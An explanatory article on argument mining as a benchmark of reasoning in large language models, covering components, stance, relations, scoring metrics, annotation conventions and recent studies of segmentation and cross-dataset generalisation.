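# Argument mining as a test of reasoning in large language models

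## What argument mining asks of a model, and why it is used to test reasoning

Argument mining is the automatic analysis of arguments in ordinary text. An argument-mining program finds the claims in a passage and the reasons for and against them, works out which statements support or attack which others, and identifies the side the passage takes. Some programs also look for bad arguments. The practical motive is to save labour. In *Large Language Models in Argument Mining*, a survey of about 250 papers, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) estimate that mapping the arguments in a fairly short text by hand takes hundreds or even thousands of hours. The people who want such maps, including lawyers, fact-checkers and forum moderators, have a great deal of text to analyse.

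More recently, researchers have used argument mining to test large language models. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given an instruction in plain language (a prompt), it will write an essay for or against almost anything, or label the parts of somebody else's essay. Researchers use the tests to find out whether it labels essays as well as it writes them.

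### A worked example

Here is a short invented passage about charging cars to enter a city centre, with its sentences numbered.

> (1) The council will vote in March on a plan for the city centre. (2) The city should charge cars to enter the centre. (3) A charge would cut traffic there. (4) Some drivers would take the bus instead. (5) It is true that a charge would be hard on low-paid workers who have to drive.

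Sentence 1 only gives background. The other four are argument components, which are stretches of text that play a role in an argument. Sentence 2 is the claim, the statement the author is arguing for. The other three are premises, statements the author offers as reasons for or against a claim. The passage also has three relations, which are directed links between two components, usually support or attack.

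| Sentence | Component | Relation | Stance on the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | neither |
| 2 | claim | none going out | for |
| 3 | premise | supports 2 | for |
| 4 | premise | supports 3 | for |
| 5 | premise | attacks 2 | against |

Stance is the side a passage takes on a stated position: for, against or neither. The passage as a whole supports the charge, although its last sentence alone opposes it. Li and colleagues point out that stance always has a target, unlike sentiment, which is the positive or negative feeling in a text. The sentence "The traffic in the centre is unbearable" is negative in sentiment, but in this debate it most likely supports the charge.

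If sentence 4 is replaced with "The country's best-known television chef says that it would," the argument becomes an appeal to expert opinion, a common argumentation scheme (a recurring pattern of everyday inference). Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are checks that an argument of that pattern must pass to be acceptable. One question for this scheme is whether the source is an expert in the right field. A chef is not an expert on traffic, so the argument is a fallacy, meaning that it looks acceptable but fails a check its scheme requires. If the source were a traffic engineer who has studied charges in other cities, the argument would pass that check, though its form would hardly change.

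The traditional way to automate the analysis has three steps, described in *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark of argument tasks for language models. The first step cuts the text into components and drops anything with no argumentative function. The second labels each component's role, and the third decides whether two components are related and, if so, how. Components need not be whole sentences. For example, "A charge would cut traffic because some drivers would take the bus" contains two components, and a program would have to separate them and identify that the second supports the first.

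### Gold labels and scores

Testers score a model by comparing its answers with those of human annotators, who read the texts under written guidelines and record their decisions. The answer the annotators settle on for each item is called its gold label. For the UKP corpus, a widely used collection of some 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, seven crowd workers independently labelled the sentences as arguments for, arguments against or no argument. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) describes the corpus this way and uses it to test a range of recent models.

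Suppose a model has to pick out the claims among 100 sentences, 20 of which annotators marked as claims. The results below are invented.

| | Gold: claim | Gold: not a claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: claim | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Model: not a claim | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's picks that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the real claims that the model found: 15 of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

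F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The same sum for the other class, "not a claim", has a precision of 70/75 and a recall of 70/80, and comes to 0.90. Macro F1 is the plain average of the per-class scores, here 0.78. (Many papers multiply by 100 and write 78.)

Averaging in this way exposes a model that labels every sentence "not a claim". It gets 80 of the 100 sentences right, so its accuracy is 0.80, close to the 0.85 of the model that found some of the claims. But its F1 is zero on claims and 0.89 on the other class, for a macro F1 of 0.44. In most argument corpora the class of interest is the rare one, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a model that always chooses the common class would have scored.

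Kappa measures agreement between annotators and discounts the agreement to expect by chance. Read the same table as the work of two people, one marking 25 claims and the other 20. They agree on 85 sentences. Two people who marked claims at random at those rates would both say "claim" 5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.20) and both say "not a claim" 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.80), which makes 0.65 by luck alone. So

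kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 0.57 is only moderate, although 85 per cent agreement sounds high. Pietroń and colleagues report 0.723 for the UKP labels and cite 0.7 as the usual threshold for reliability. Agreement also tends to fall as the questions depend more on the argument's structure. For IAM, a corpus with several layers of labels, Li and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure, and report 0.79 for the boundaries of components, 0.63 for stance and 0.57 for the links between claims and evidence.

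*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.6 for the human annotations behind its test and calls this an upper bound on the performance to expect from models. A model can hardly be more accurate than the answer key, so the idea is reasonable, but kappa and F1 are different scales. In the invented table, the same hundred decisions give a kappa of 0.57 and a macro F1 of 0.78, so a kappa of 0.6 does not mean that the highest possible F1 is 0.6.

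### From hand-built features to prompted models

Research on argument mining picked up around 2013, when the main computational linguistics conferences began to host workshops on it. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, early systems used rules or hand-chosen features, such as the length of a sentence, its sentiment, the number of hedges, and connectives like "because". A statistical classifier, often a support vector machine, then learned how much weight to give each feature. Recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence word by word, took over part of that work from about 2016, and BERT and its relative RoBERTa later took over most of the rest. These two networks first learn general patterns from a large body of unlabelled text and are then trained further (fine-tuned) on a few thousand labelled arguments. Large language models could be prompted instead. A question as simple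 as "Is the following sentence a claim?" was enough to match the older feature-based systems without any training on the task, though small changes of wording could flip a stance label. In the comparison by Pietroń and colleagues, the F1 score on the UKP corpus rose from about 0.43 for a recurrent network to 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

### Why analysis might test what writing does not

A model asked to argue for the charge could give hundreds of different acceptable answers, and one trained on thousands of opinion columns can produce such an answer by continuing the way those columns usually do. But the question of which statement sentence 4 supports has only one correct answer, which the annotators fixed in advance, so fluency earns no credit.

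Gemechu and colleagues build their test on this difference. They say that a model asked to continue an argument will produce something probable, and that it is then hard to judge whether the continuation is appropriate. They therefore take arguments that people have already mapped, remove a component, and have the model choose the missing piece from five options. The wrong options come from the same argument, so an option should not stand out just because it is on topic.

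Recent evidence suggests that sounding persuasive is different from arguing well. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on a UK political topic between humans and language models, and judged the 22 participants in two ways. Crowd workers made 9,702 pairwise judgements of persuasiveness, and the models dominated that ranking. A program that applied a formal theory of persuasion dialogue to the same debates placed the models substantially lower, while the humans remained competitive. Giving the models retrieved documents, or several cooperating agents, widened the gap. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the formal rules are a fair account of arguing well. The debates also tested only how models produce arguments, so they do not show how well the same models would analyse them. Still, the results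 are a good reason not to infer a model's skill in analysis from the quality of its prose.

Pietroń and colleagues say the analysis requires handling implicit premises, pragmatic context (what the situation adds to the words) and fine distinctions between support, attack and neutrality. The passage about the charge involves all of these. Sentence 3 supports sentence 2 only if less traffic is worth what drivers would pay for it, which the author never says. Context matters even more for a sentence like "Fewer people would drive to the shops," which a resident who wants quiet streets would offer as a reason for the charge and a shopkeeper as a reason against it. A model must also work out which sentence supports which. Sentences 3 and 4 are plainly about the same thing, and a program that only measured how related they are would link them without identifying which was the reason and which the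 result.

Pietroń and colleagues contrast argument classification with the standard benchmarks, most of which consist of multiple-choice questions, logical puzzles or programming tasks that can often be solved by applying a rule. They consider it a particularly informative test for that reason. They describe identifying the relation between statements as the most demanding part, because it requires semantic and logical analysis of several pieces of text at once. Gemechu and colleagues similarly argue that arithmetic, logic puzzles and theorem proving are easy to control but risk misrepresenting how a model copes with reasoning as people practise it. They add that argumentative reasoning is not "the sole or definitive test of reasoning ability" and that it complements the others.

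That modesty has held up better than their conclusion, which comes close to saying that any model able to reason should be able to parse arguments, and that failure is therefore evidence against reasoning in general. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in complexity theory, among 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by Anthropic models, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Given these results, a poor score on argument mining can no longer support the conclusion that language models do not reason, and the open question is what the analysis of arguments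 measures that mathematics does not.

Argument mining may test whether a model can recover what a writer left out. A proof that a computer can check has to state every assumption, and the validity of a step doesn't depend on who wrote it or for whom. In the passage about the charge, the writer left the main assumption unstated and, in sentence 5, conceded a point without giving up the claim. To follow that, a reader has to work out what the writer was using each sentence to do. A model could be very good at checkable proofs and mediocre at this, or the reverse, so this ability needs a separate test.

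### The objection from convention

Annotation guidelines differ between projects, so an answer key reflects its project's conventions as well as the argument in the text. A model may therefore score poorly only because it did not know those conventions.

Datasets differ in what they count as an argument. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) compares 17 English datasets, with about 345,000 sentences in total, that label sentences as argument or no argument. Eleven define an argument by the presence of a claim, but a claim is a conclusion in one dataset and the expression of a stance in several others. Another dataset bases its labels on signal words such as "so", "if" and "but". The share of sentences that count as arguments ranges from under 2 per cent in a set of Wikipedia articles to 83 per cent in a set from online debates. Much of that spread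 must come from the texts and how the compilers chose them, since people argue more in debates than in encyclopedia articles. But the definitions also matter, as the running example shows. Under a claim-based definition, sentence 2 is an argument and sentence 4 is not. The UKP corpus requires evidence or reasoning that supports or opposes the topic, so sentence 2, which states a position without giving a reason, would not count, while sentence 4 arguably would. A model could therefore understand the passage perfectly and still mislabel both sentences by applying the wrong definition.

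Datasets differ in more than that one yes-or-no label. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) lists datasets that split components into claims and premises and others with finer roles such as "proposal" and "observation", datasets with different sets of relations, and some that force every argument into a tree where others allow any network of links. Datasets can also define the same term differently. According to Li and colleagues, a "premise" is a full clause in IAM but the shortest sufficient stretch of text in another corpus, ARIES. They also cite preliminary work in which automatically mapping between the label sets of different corpora raised scores on unfamiliar data by 6 to 8 points, about as much as many of the improvements that papers credit to better models.

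*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) makes a more general version of the objection. It argues that when a model scores poorly with only a simple prompt, the cause is usually a mismatch between the benchmark's conventions and the model's own reading of the text, and seldom a lack of knowledge. As evidence, it reports that F1 rose once the model had guidelines. The experiments cover annotation in general, so they make this explanation likely for argument mining but don't establish it there.

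A dataset's conventions can also make a model look more capable than it is. Feger and colleagues fine-tuned four BERT-type models, which did well on familiar datasets but markedly worse on unseen ones. This may be because arguments and non-arguments were almost indistinguishable in length, grammar and readability but differed in their content words, so a model could do well by learning which subjects tend to come with the label "argument". Such a model might flag any sentence containing "charge" and "traffic". These were small models trained on the datasets in question. A large model that works from a prompt has not had that training, unless the test data were in the text it learned from.

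Pietroń and colleagues value arguments as test material because they are ambiguous and depend on context, but this ambiguity also makes a single gold label hard to defend. When the researchers rechecked one batch of GPT-5.2's apparent errors, nearly half were borderline cases.

So some errors are stronger evidence of poor reasoning than others. If a model ends a premise two words early, or labels sentence 3 a claim because sentence 4 supports it, it may only have lacked the relevant guideline. A model that labels sentence 5 a reason for the charge has misread the argument, because it is hard to imagine guidelines that would allow that label. For the cases in between, the tester can add the annotators' guidelines to the prompt and run the test again. Any improvement probably comes from knowing the annotators' conventions, though guidelines usually contain worked examples, which may also help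 the model reason.

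## Finding argument components and naming their role

The first two steps of argument mining are cutting the text into components (segmentation) and giving each component a role. Mistakes in these steps affect later ones, because a model cannot link a premise to a claim it never found. But many of these mistakes are only disagreements with the annotators about where a component begins.

### Choices that shape the score

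Many datasets label whole sentences, and only as argument or not. Annotators then can't disagree about boundaries, but a sentence that contains both a claim and its premise gets a single label. Other datasets let a component be any stretch of text. The best known is the Persuasive Essays corpus, which Stab and Gurevych published in 2017. It has 402 student essays with 6,089 components, or about 15 per essay.

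A tester who works with units smaller than a sentence must also decide whether the model should find the boundaries itself. Caputo, Greco and La Cava (2026), in *Argument Component Segmentation with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, point out that most work on labelling roles gives the model components that people have already marked, though real texts rarely come with such markings. Supplying the components also gives away part of the answer, because a model that receives sentences 2 to 5 of the passage about the charge as components does not have to work out that sentence 1 is only background.

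If the model finds its own boundaries, the score depends heavily on how closely they have to match the annotators'. Suppose sentence 2 had read "I think the city should charge cars to enter the centre." In an essay that Caputo and colleagues reproduce, the annotators left "I firmly believe that" outside the component, so assume the gold component here is the nine words from "the city" to "the centre". A model that marks all eleven words has found the right claim but starts it two words too early.

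| Scoring rule | Calculation | Credit for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the two spans differ | 0 |
| Overlap of at least 80 per cent | 9 shared words out of 11, or 82 per cent | 1 |
| Overlap of at least 90 per cent | the same 82 per cent | 0 |
| F1 over shared words | precision 9/11, recall 9/9 | 0.90 |
| Label for each word | 8 of 11 labels right | 0.73 |

The last row uses BIO labels, a common scheme in which B marks the word that begins a component, I a word inside one and O a word outside. The model mislabels "I" and "think", which should be O, and "the", which should be B. Exact match counts this error twice, because the model's eleven-word span is a false positive and the missed nine-word gold span is a false negative. If the model marked the other three components correctly, its F1 for the whole passage would be 0.75.

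Role labels depend on the scheme too. The Persuasive Essays corpus has three: the major claim is the author's overall position, claims bear directly on it, and premises support the claims. Under that scheme, sentence 2 is the major claim, sentences 3 and 5 are claims, and sentence 4 is a premise. Under the simpler scheme of claims and premises, sentences 3 and 5 are premises. AbstRCT, a corpus of 659 abstracts of randomised medical trials, labels major claims, claims and evidence, but researchers usually merge the major claims with the other claims and treat the evidence as premises.

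### One system, with and without the annotators' boundaries

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, published in May 2026, shows how much component boundaries can matter, because the researchers ran the same system on the components it had identified and on the gold-standard ones. The full system has twelve stages, most of them optional, and works mainly by asking a language model a series of narrow questions. The optional stages include rewriting components for clarity and adding unstated premises, neither of which would suit a benchmark that scores the original wording.

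The benchmark experiments used four stages. The model lists the components and picks out the main conclusion. It then names the components that support or attack that conclusion, and does the same for each of those components. In the passage about the charge, it should start from sentence 2, find sentences 3 and 5, and then find sentence 4 under sentence 3. In the last stage, the model tries to attach any remaining components. The system derives the roles from the finished map, so a wrong link can produce a wrong role. The main conclusion becomes the major claim, components attached directly to it become claims, and the rest become premises.

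The researchers first tested the fuller system on 42 short arguments from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini. A human judge compared the results with the book's diagrams and ignored small differences in wording. The system identified the main conclusion 92.5 per cent of the time and reached an F1 of 0.76 on components. It often lost credit for merging two sentences that were separate in the book, even though the meaning was the same.

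They then used the Persuasive Essays corpus and AbstRCT, where a component had to match the gold annotation exactly. The table also includes a system that Morio and colleagues trained for these tasks in 2022. All figures are F1 scores.

| Corpus and system | Boundaries | Roles | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, own components | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| Essays, gold components | supplied | 0.63 | 0.23 |
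| Essays, 2022 system, own components | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Abstracts, own components | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Abstracts, gold components | supplied | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Abstracts, 2022 system, own components | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that finding the spans is the main bottleneck, and they support this by relaxing how closely a predicted component must match the gold one. When a 60 per cent overlap was enough, F1 was about 0.82 on the essays and 0.68 on the abstracts. At 80 per cent it was still above 0.60 on both, but on the essays it dropped almost to zero as the required overlap approached 100 per cent. That drop is hard to reconcile with the 0.33 in the table, which also required an exact match, and the paper does not explain the difference. The model mostly found the right text but cut it in slightly the wrong place, which is far more a matter of convention than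 of reasoning.

On the essays, though, boundaries cannot be the whole problem. Even with gold components, the new system scored 0.23 on links, less than half the score of the 2022 system, which had to find its own components. This may be because the essays are much longer than the abstracts. On the abstracts, the new system beat the older one, 0.52 to 0.40, and the researchers present this as an improvement on the state of the art. But the comparison is unfair because only the new system had the gold components.

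Small boundary errors lower link scores so much because a link has two ends, and both must be right. If a model gets 80 per cent of its spans exactly right and its errors are independent, at most 64 per cent of its links (0.80 × 0.80) can count as correct, even if it never misjudges a relation. If it also judges 80 per cent of relations correctly, the figure falls to 51 per cent.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few badly written essays, more links survive, up to a limit of 80 per cent. A main claim also has many links, so a wrong boundary there loses more links than one elsewhere. In the passage about the charge, two of the three links point to sentence 2. If the model includes "I think" in that component, exact match rejects both.

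The same calculation roughly fits the abstracts. Treating F1 as a share gives 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.52, or about 0.19, and the system scored 0.21. For the essays it gives about 0.025, six times the reported 0.004. This suggests the share of exact matches on the essays was below 0.33, as the results with looser matching also imply.

Readers should therefore look for the score with gold components before using a low end-to-end score to judge how well a model understands arguments. If that score isn't reported, one that accepts partial overlap is the next best option.

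### Training models to mark up the text

If boundaries are largely a convention, a model should be able to learn them from examples, and several results from 2026 show that it can. Caputo and colleagues have a model copy out the text and insert a tag before and after each component. Some earlier work used a single separator between components. That method assigns every word to a component, so it would have made sentence 1 of the passage about the charge a component by default.

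The researchers fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on one consumer graphics card. On the essays, the F1 over BIO labels was 0.91 for Mistral, 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.71 for Llama 3.1. Llama's score rose to 0.86 when they ignored the difference between B and I, so about half of its shortfall from a perfect score came from errors in marking where components begin. The models tended to leave out opening words that the human annotators kept. On the medical abstracts, all three scored about 0.9.

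The same models scored between 0.17 and 0.28 on the essays when given only a prompt, and between 0.34 and 0.42 when also given a few solved examples. Fine-tuning therefore brought a very large improvement. Because the training was short and used only 322 essays, it probably taught the models what these annotators count as a component and how to produce the required format, rather than how to reason.

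Caputo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to label the role of each component, then compared the results on human and automatic boundaries. With automatic boundaries, macro F1 was 0.04 to 0.07 lower on the essays and less than 0.01 lower on the abstracts. This loss is far smaller than in the pipeline above, partly because their segments were better, but also because they pair each predicted component with the closest gold one, so a correct role still counts when the boundary is off by two words.

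Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) combine the two steps in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*. They fine-tune a model to copy the text and insert separate tags for claims and premises, then score it by macro F1 over five labels: the beginning and inside of a claim, the beginning and inside of a premise, and everything else. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.893 on the essays over five runs. *Compact Prompting in Instruction-tuned LLMs for Joint Argumentative Component Detection* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) had reported 0.878 in March for an earlier version of the work. The "everything else" label is easy and raises the average. Without it, the September figure of 0.893 would be 0.872.

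The 0.893 is slightly above the 0.886 that Stab and Gurevych reported as the human upper bound. Elguendouze and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the model is better than people. The human figure measures how much individual annotators agree, while the model was trained on one fixed set of answers and only has to reproduce its patterns.

The 0.893 also leaves out some of the text that the model garbled. When copying out the texts, Llama-3 reproduced only 92 per cent of the words exactly, and the strict version of the score excludes words that no longer line up with the original. When the researchers realigned the texts and recovered those passages, the score fell to 0.845. They maintain that the model still beats the strongest earlier system, but their own table gives 0.867 for a feature-based system from 2017. The much older GPT-2, which copied almost perfectly, scored about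 0.84 under either method. A tester who uses this kind of output should check how faithfully the model copied the text and include the damaged passages in the score.

Less tidy texts were harder. Llama-3 scored 0.71 on transcripts of US presidential debates and 0.56 on web comments about education, although the web corpus has only 733 components to learn from. With no training and at most one solved example, the models generally scored below 0.23 on every corpus. These low scores are weak evidence about current models, because the three models tested date from 2019 to 2024 and the prompt described claims as "central assertions" without giving any rule for where one starts. With no example, Llama-3 also preserved only a third of the essay text, so its low score partly reflects poor copying.

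One of the mistakes that Elguendouze and colleagues reproduce from a fine-tuned model looks like a failure to understand the sentence. The model ended the claim "you just don't want to raise taxes on people" after the word "raise", which destroys its meaning. Two other mistakes don't look like failures of this kind. In one, the model added the word "job" after "this" when copying "She's been doing this for 30 years", which is harmless but breaks the match. In the other, the model labelled a remark about a long-prepared strategy a premise where the annotators had labelled it a claim, and the researchers consider the model's label arguably better.

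Their examples also show that conventions differ between corpora. In a debate, the gold claim begins "I think I could go to Washington", but in an essay, the annotators left "I think" outside the claim. The researchers also trained models on all the corpora together, and these models had to learn which convention applies to which kind of text. The best of them scored 0.78.

### Whether the skill carries over to other texts

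A model that has only learned one corpus's conventions should do worse on another. Caputo and colleagues tested this by training models on either essays or medical abstracts and testing them on the other. Models trained on essays still scored between 0.68 and 0.79 on the abstracts, but models trained on abstracts scored between 0.21 and 0.29 on the essays, about the same as models with no training. The researchers attribute the difference to the technical vocabulary of the abstracts and the richer argument structure of the essays.

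Feger and colleagues ran a much broader test, in which models classified whole sentences as arguments or not. From each of 17 datasets they drew 1,700 sentences, half of them arguments. They trained four BERT-type models on each dataset separately and tested them on all 17. When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best macro F1 averaged 0.79. When they came from different datasets, 97 per cent of the best scores were below that average, 62 per cent were below 0.65, and 8 per cent were below 0.5, which is about what random guessing would achieve on balanced data.

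Some transfers did work. BERT reached 0.82 on the medical abstracts after training on scientific papers about sustainable development. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the remaining one gave average scores of 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for training on a single dataset. Part of the general drop must come from the datasets' different definitions of an argument.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers removed function words such as "the" and "because", other discourse markers, and punctuation. This cut about half the words. Sentence 3 of the passage about the charge would shrink to something like "charge cut traffic". A model that recognises arguments by how they are put together should then do much worse. RoBERTa's average score over all the pairs of datasets did not fall, and those of BERT and DistilBERT fell by at most 0.02. The largest drop was 0.05,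 for WRAP, a model with extra pre-training meant to help it recognise arguments on new topics.

Those averages are weaker evidence than they look, because scores that start around 0.58 have little room to fall. The results within single datasets are more informative. The best score fell from 0.79 to 0.78 on the UKP corpus, from 0.89 to 0.87 on the medical abstracts and from 0.78 to 0.73 on the essays. The exception was AEC, which bases its labels on signal words such as "so" and "but". Its best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59, which shows that the procedure did remove such cues.

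The paper does not say explicitly whether the researchers retrained the models on the shortened sentences or only tested the original models on them. It describes repeating these experiments with new samples and new training initialisations, which suggests retraining. If so, the result shows that models can score nearly as well using content words alone, but not that the original models ignored words like "because". Relying on content words is also not always a shortcut, since "charge cut traffic" still looks like a reason to anyone who knows the debate. There is good evidence that these models relied on subject matter, but the word-removal test does not prove it.

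A large generative model, unlike these four small models, can read a dataset's guidelines before it answers. Touché, an annual competition on argument analysis, tested some large models in 2026 with a task that Marc Feger helped to organise. According to Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026* (2026), teams received sentences from ten of the 17 datasets, with links to the source documents and, where they existed, the annotators' guidelines. The organisers ranked the entries on 340 tweets from TACO, which was not among those ten datasets. Each tweet had three gold labels, one each under TACO's own scheme, the guidelines for the Persuasive Essays corpus and the guidelines for a corpus of US election debates.

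| Entry | Macro F1 on the new tweets | Macro F1 on the ten familiar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extracted context | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-27B with refined prompts | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A different system for each dataset (hybrid) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa with guideline summaries | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B with guideline information | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The fine-tuned Mistral model had the best score of all eight entries on the familiar datasets and the worst on the new tweets. So the weakness that Feger and colleagues found in BERT-type models also appears in a fine-tuned generative model with 7 billion parameters. The Mistral model scored 0.51 on TACO's own labels, and 0.62 and 0.65 when the labels followed the guidelines for the essays and the debates. Both the essays and the debates were in its training data, so this is the pattern to expect from a model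 that has learned particular datasets.

GPT-5.2 did better on the new tweets than on the familiar datasets. Touché's September workshop programme (2026) describes this entry, by Johannes Widera, as in-context learning, in which the model works from material in the prompt and its weights do not change. *How to handle different types of out-of-distribution scenarios in computational argumentation*, an earlier comparison, also found that in-context learning does well when the kind of text changes, though not under every kind of shift. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.79 under the three sets of labels. How strongly these scores show that it followed the guidelines depends on how many tweets change label between sets.

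The results are the best evidence so far that a large model can identify arguments without having learned patterns specific to one dataset, but they come from a single set of tweets. TACO was already public, so GPT-5.2 may have seen some of the tweets in training, although the organisers altered and anonymised them. Because the entries differed in model, prompt and training at once, the table cannot show which of these caused the differences in results. The competition did not include a word-removal test, so the large models may also rely on subject matter, only more successfully.

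## Deciding which statements support or attack which

Once a model has the components, it has to decide whether two of them are linked, which one is the reason, and whether the reason supports or attacks the other. Papers often merge these three decisions into one task called relation classification, or give the model the answer to one or two of them. Pietroń and colleagues use "argument relation classification" to mean judging which side a sentence takes on a topic. Scores reported under the same name can therefore come from quite different tests.

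### Link, direction and type

The passage about the charge needs one more sentence to show all three decisions at work:

> (6) But the plan exempts drivers on low pay.

Sentence 6 attacks sentence 5, which attacks the claim. Sentence 6 therefore helps the claim indirectly, although it is marked as an attack in the map.

| Pair | Linked? | Direction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | yes | 3 to 2 | support |
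| 3 and 4 | yes | 4 to 3 | support |
| 2 and 5 | yes | 5 to 2 | attack |
| 5 and 6 | yes | 6 to 5 | attack |
| 2 and 4 | only through 3 | none | none |
| 2 and 6 | only through 5 | none | none |
| 4 and 5 | no | none | none |

Sentences 4 and 5 are both about drivers, but neither supports or attacks the other. Sentences 2 and 4 are harder to judge. People switching to the bus is a reason for the charge, but only because it means less traffic, and a tree allows each component only one outgoing link. A model that links 4 directly to 2 is therefore marked wrong, even though 4 does support 2 indirectly. The full version of *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* has an optional stage that deletes such shortcuts.

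The direction of a link also depends on context. Here the switch to buses explains the fall in traffic, but in another article lighter traffic might make the buses faster and so attract drivers. Corpora also differ in which way the arrow points. *Argument Mining with Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Cabessa, Hernault and Mushtaq, 2025) reproduces a training example from CDCP, a corpus of public comments on debt collection, in which the source is "No calls to employers should be allowed" and the target is "as this jeopardizes the debtor's job". The arrow there runs from the claim to its reason, while in the table above it runs from the reason to the claim. If the prompt doesn't state the convention, a model could find every link and get no credit.

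The type of link, support or attack, is often the easiest decision, because a model can usually make it by checking whether the two sentences take the same side. Sentences 2 and 3 both favour the charge, so the link is a support. Sentences 5 and 6 take opposite sides, so the link is an attack. This method works for all four links in the passage. It fails when writers criticise a weak argument for their own side, as in "Few drivers would take the bus, but the money would pay for trams."

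Some schemes also distinguish two kinds of attack, rebuttals and undercuts. Sentence 6 is a rebuttal because it disputes the truth of sentence 5. An undercut attacks the link between two components. For example, "Every other way of cutting traffic would be harder on them" accepts sentence 5 but denies that it counts against the charge. A test that only covers pairs of components can't represent undercuts.

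### Why most pairs have no link

Ten components make 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs. If the argument is a tree, every component except the main claim has one outgoing link, so only nine of the 90 pairs are linked. A model that answers "no relation" every time gets 81 pairs right:

accuracy = 81 / 90 = 0.90

F1 for "no relation" = 2 × 0.90 × 1 / (0.90 + 1) = 0.95

macro F1 over three classes = (0.95 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.32

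If the only classes are "linked" and "not linked", the same useless model has a macro F1 of 0.47. Its weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, is 0.85. The imbalance also grows with the length of the text, because a tree of n components has links for only one in n of its ordered pairs. An essay with 15 components has 14 links among 210 pairs.

Researchers simplify the task by considering only pairs from the same paragraph or by sampling a few of the unlinked pairs. Both choices change the score. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) uses one randomly chosen unlinked pair per argument in its main test, then compares two models with different numbers of unlinked pairs.

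Testing a model only on linked pairs removes the imbalance between linked and unlinked pairs. It also removes most of the difficulty, because the model no longer has to decide which pairs are linked, only whether each link is a support or an attack. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of conversations for testing, in which between 71 and 87 per cent of links are supports, so a model that always answers "support" would be right that often. Scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable, and 0.60 on all pairs may be a better result than 0.90 on linked pairs.

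### What the experiments gave the models

In *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024) used one of the simplest versions of the task. They showed each model a parent statement and a child statement, without any surrounding text, and asked whether the child supported or attacked the parent. The prompt included four solved examples. The best model, a compressed version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, averaged a macro F1 of 0.75 over ten datasets, compared with 0.68 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. These figures come from the paper's first version and differ from those in the version published in 2025.

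At the time, this was a good result for a model without training on the task. But the RoBERTa model was trained on data from Kialo, a debating website, and the other nine datasets were new to it. The experiment shows that prompting generalised better across datasets than one fine-tuned classifier, but it is weaker evidence of how prompting compares with a classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test data. Some of the test pairs were also really about stance. For the UKP corpus, the researchers made up parent statements of the form "abortion is good".

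Cabessa and colleagues tested finding links separately from naming their type. They fine-tuned eight open models on text with the gold components marked. For links, the model had to list the linked pairs, and the researchers scored every possible pair as related or unrelated. For types, the prompt already contained the linked pairs. On paragraphs from the Persuasive Essays corpus, macro F1 ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 for links and from 0.82 to 0.96 for types. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.81 on links and 0.96 on types.

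Cabessa and colleagues report a link score of 0.835 on the essays, above the previous best of 0.827. The model that achieved it also received tags marking the introduction, body and conclusion. In their ablation, which compares versions of the input, the best score without such tags was 0.820, slightly below the older system's.

The ablation also suggests that the models use paragraph boundaries to find links. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 received whole essays instead of single paragraphs, its link score fell from 0.81 to 0.50. That is hardly better than the 0.48 it would get on a 15-component essay by calling every pair unrelated. A compressed version of the same model fell only to 0.66, so the size of the drop is uncertain. With the tags, both versions recovered to 0.77. Links in this corpus stay within paragraphs, so a model given the paragraph boundaries can rule out most pairs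 without considering their content.

Giving each component's gold role in the prompt helped even more, raising the score on paragraphs from 0.81 to 0.93. If a paragraph has one claim and several premises, linking every premise to the claim will often be right, whatever the sentences mean. Cabessa and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the relative positions of components, though they did not test this directly. A high link score may therefore partly reflect knowledge of how student essays are laid out.

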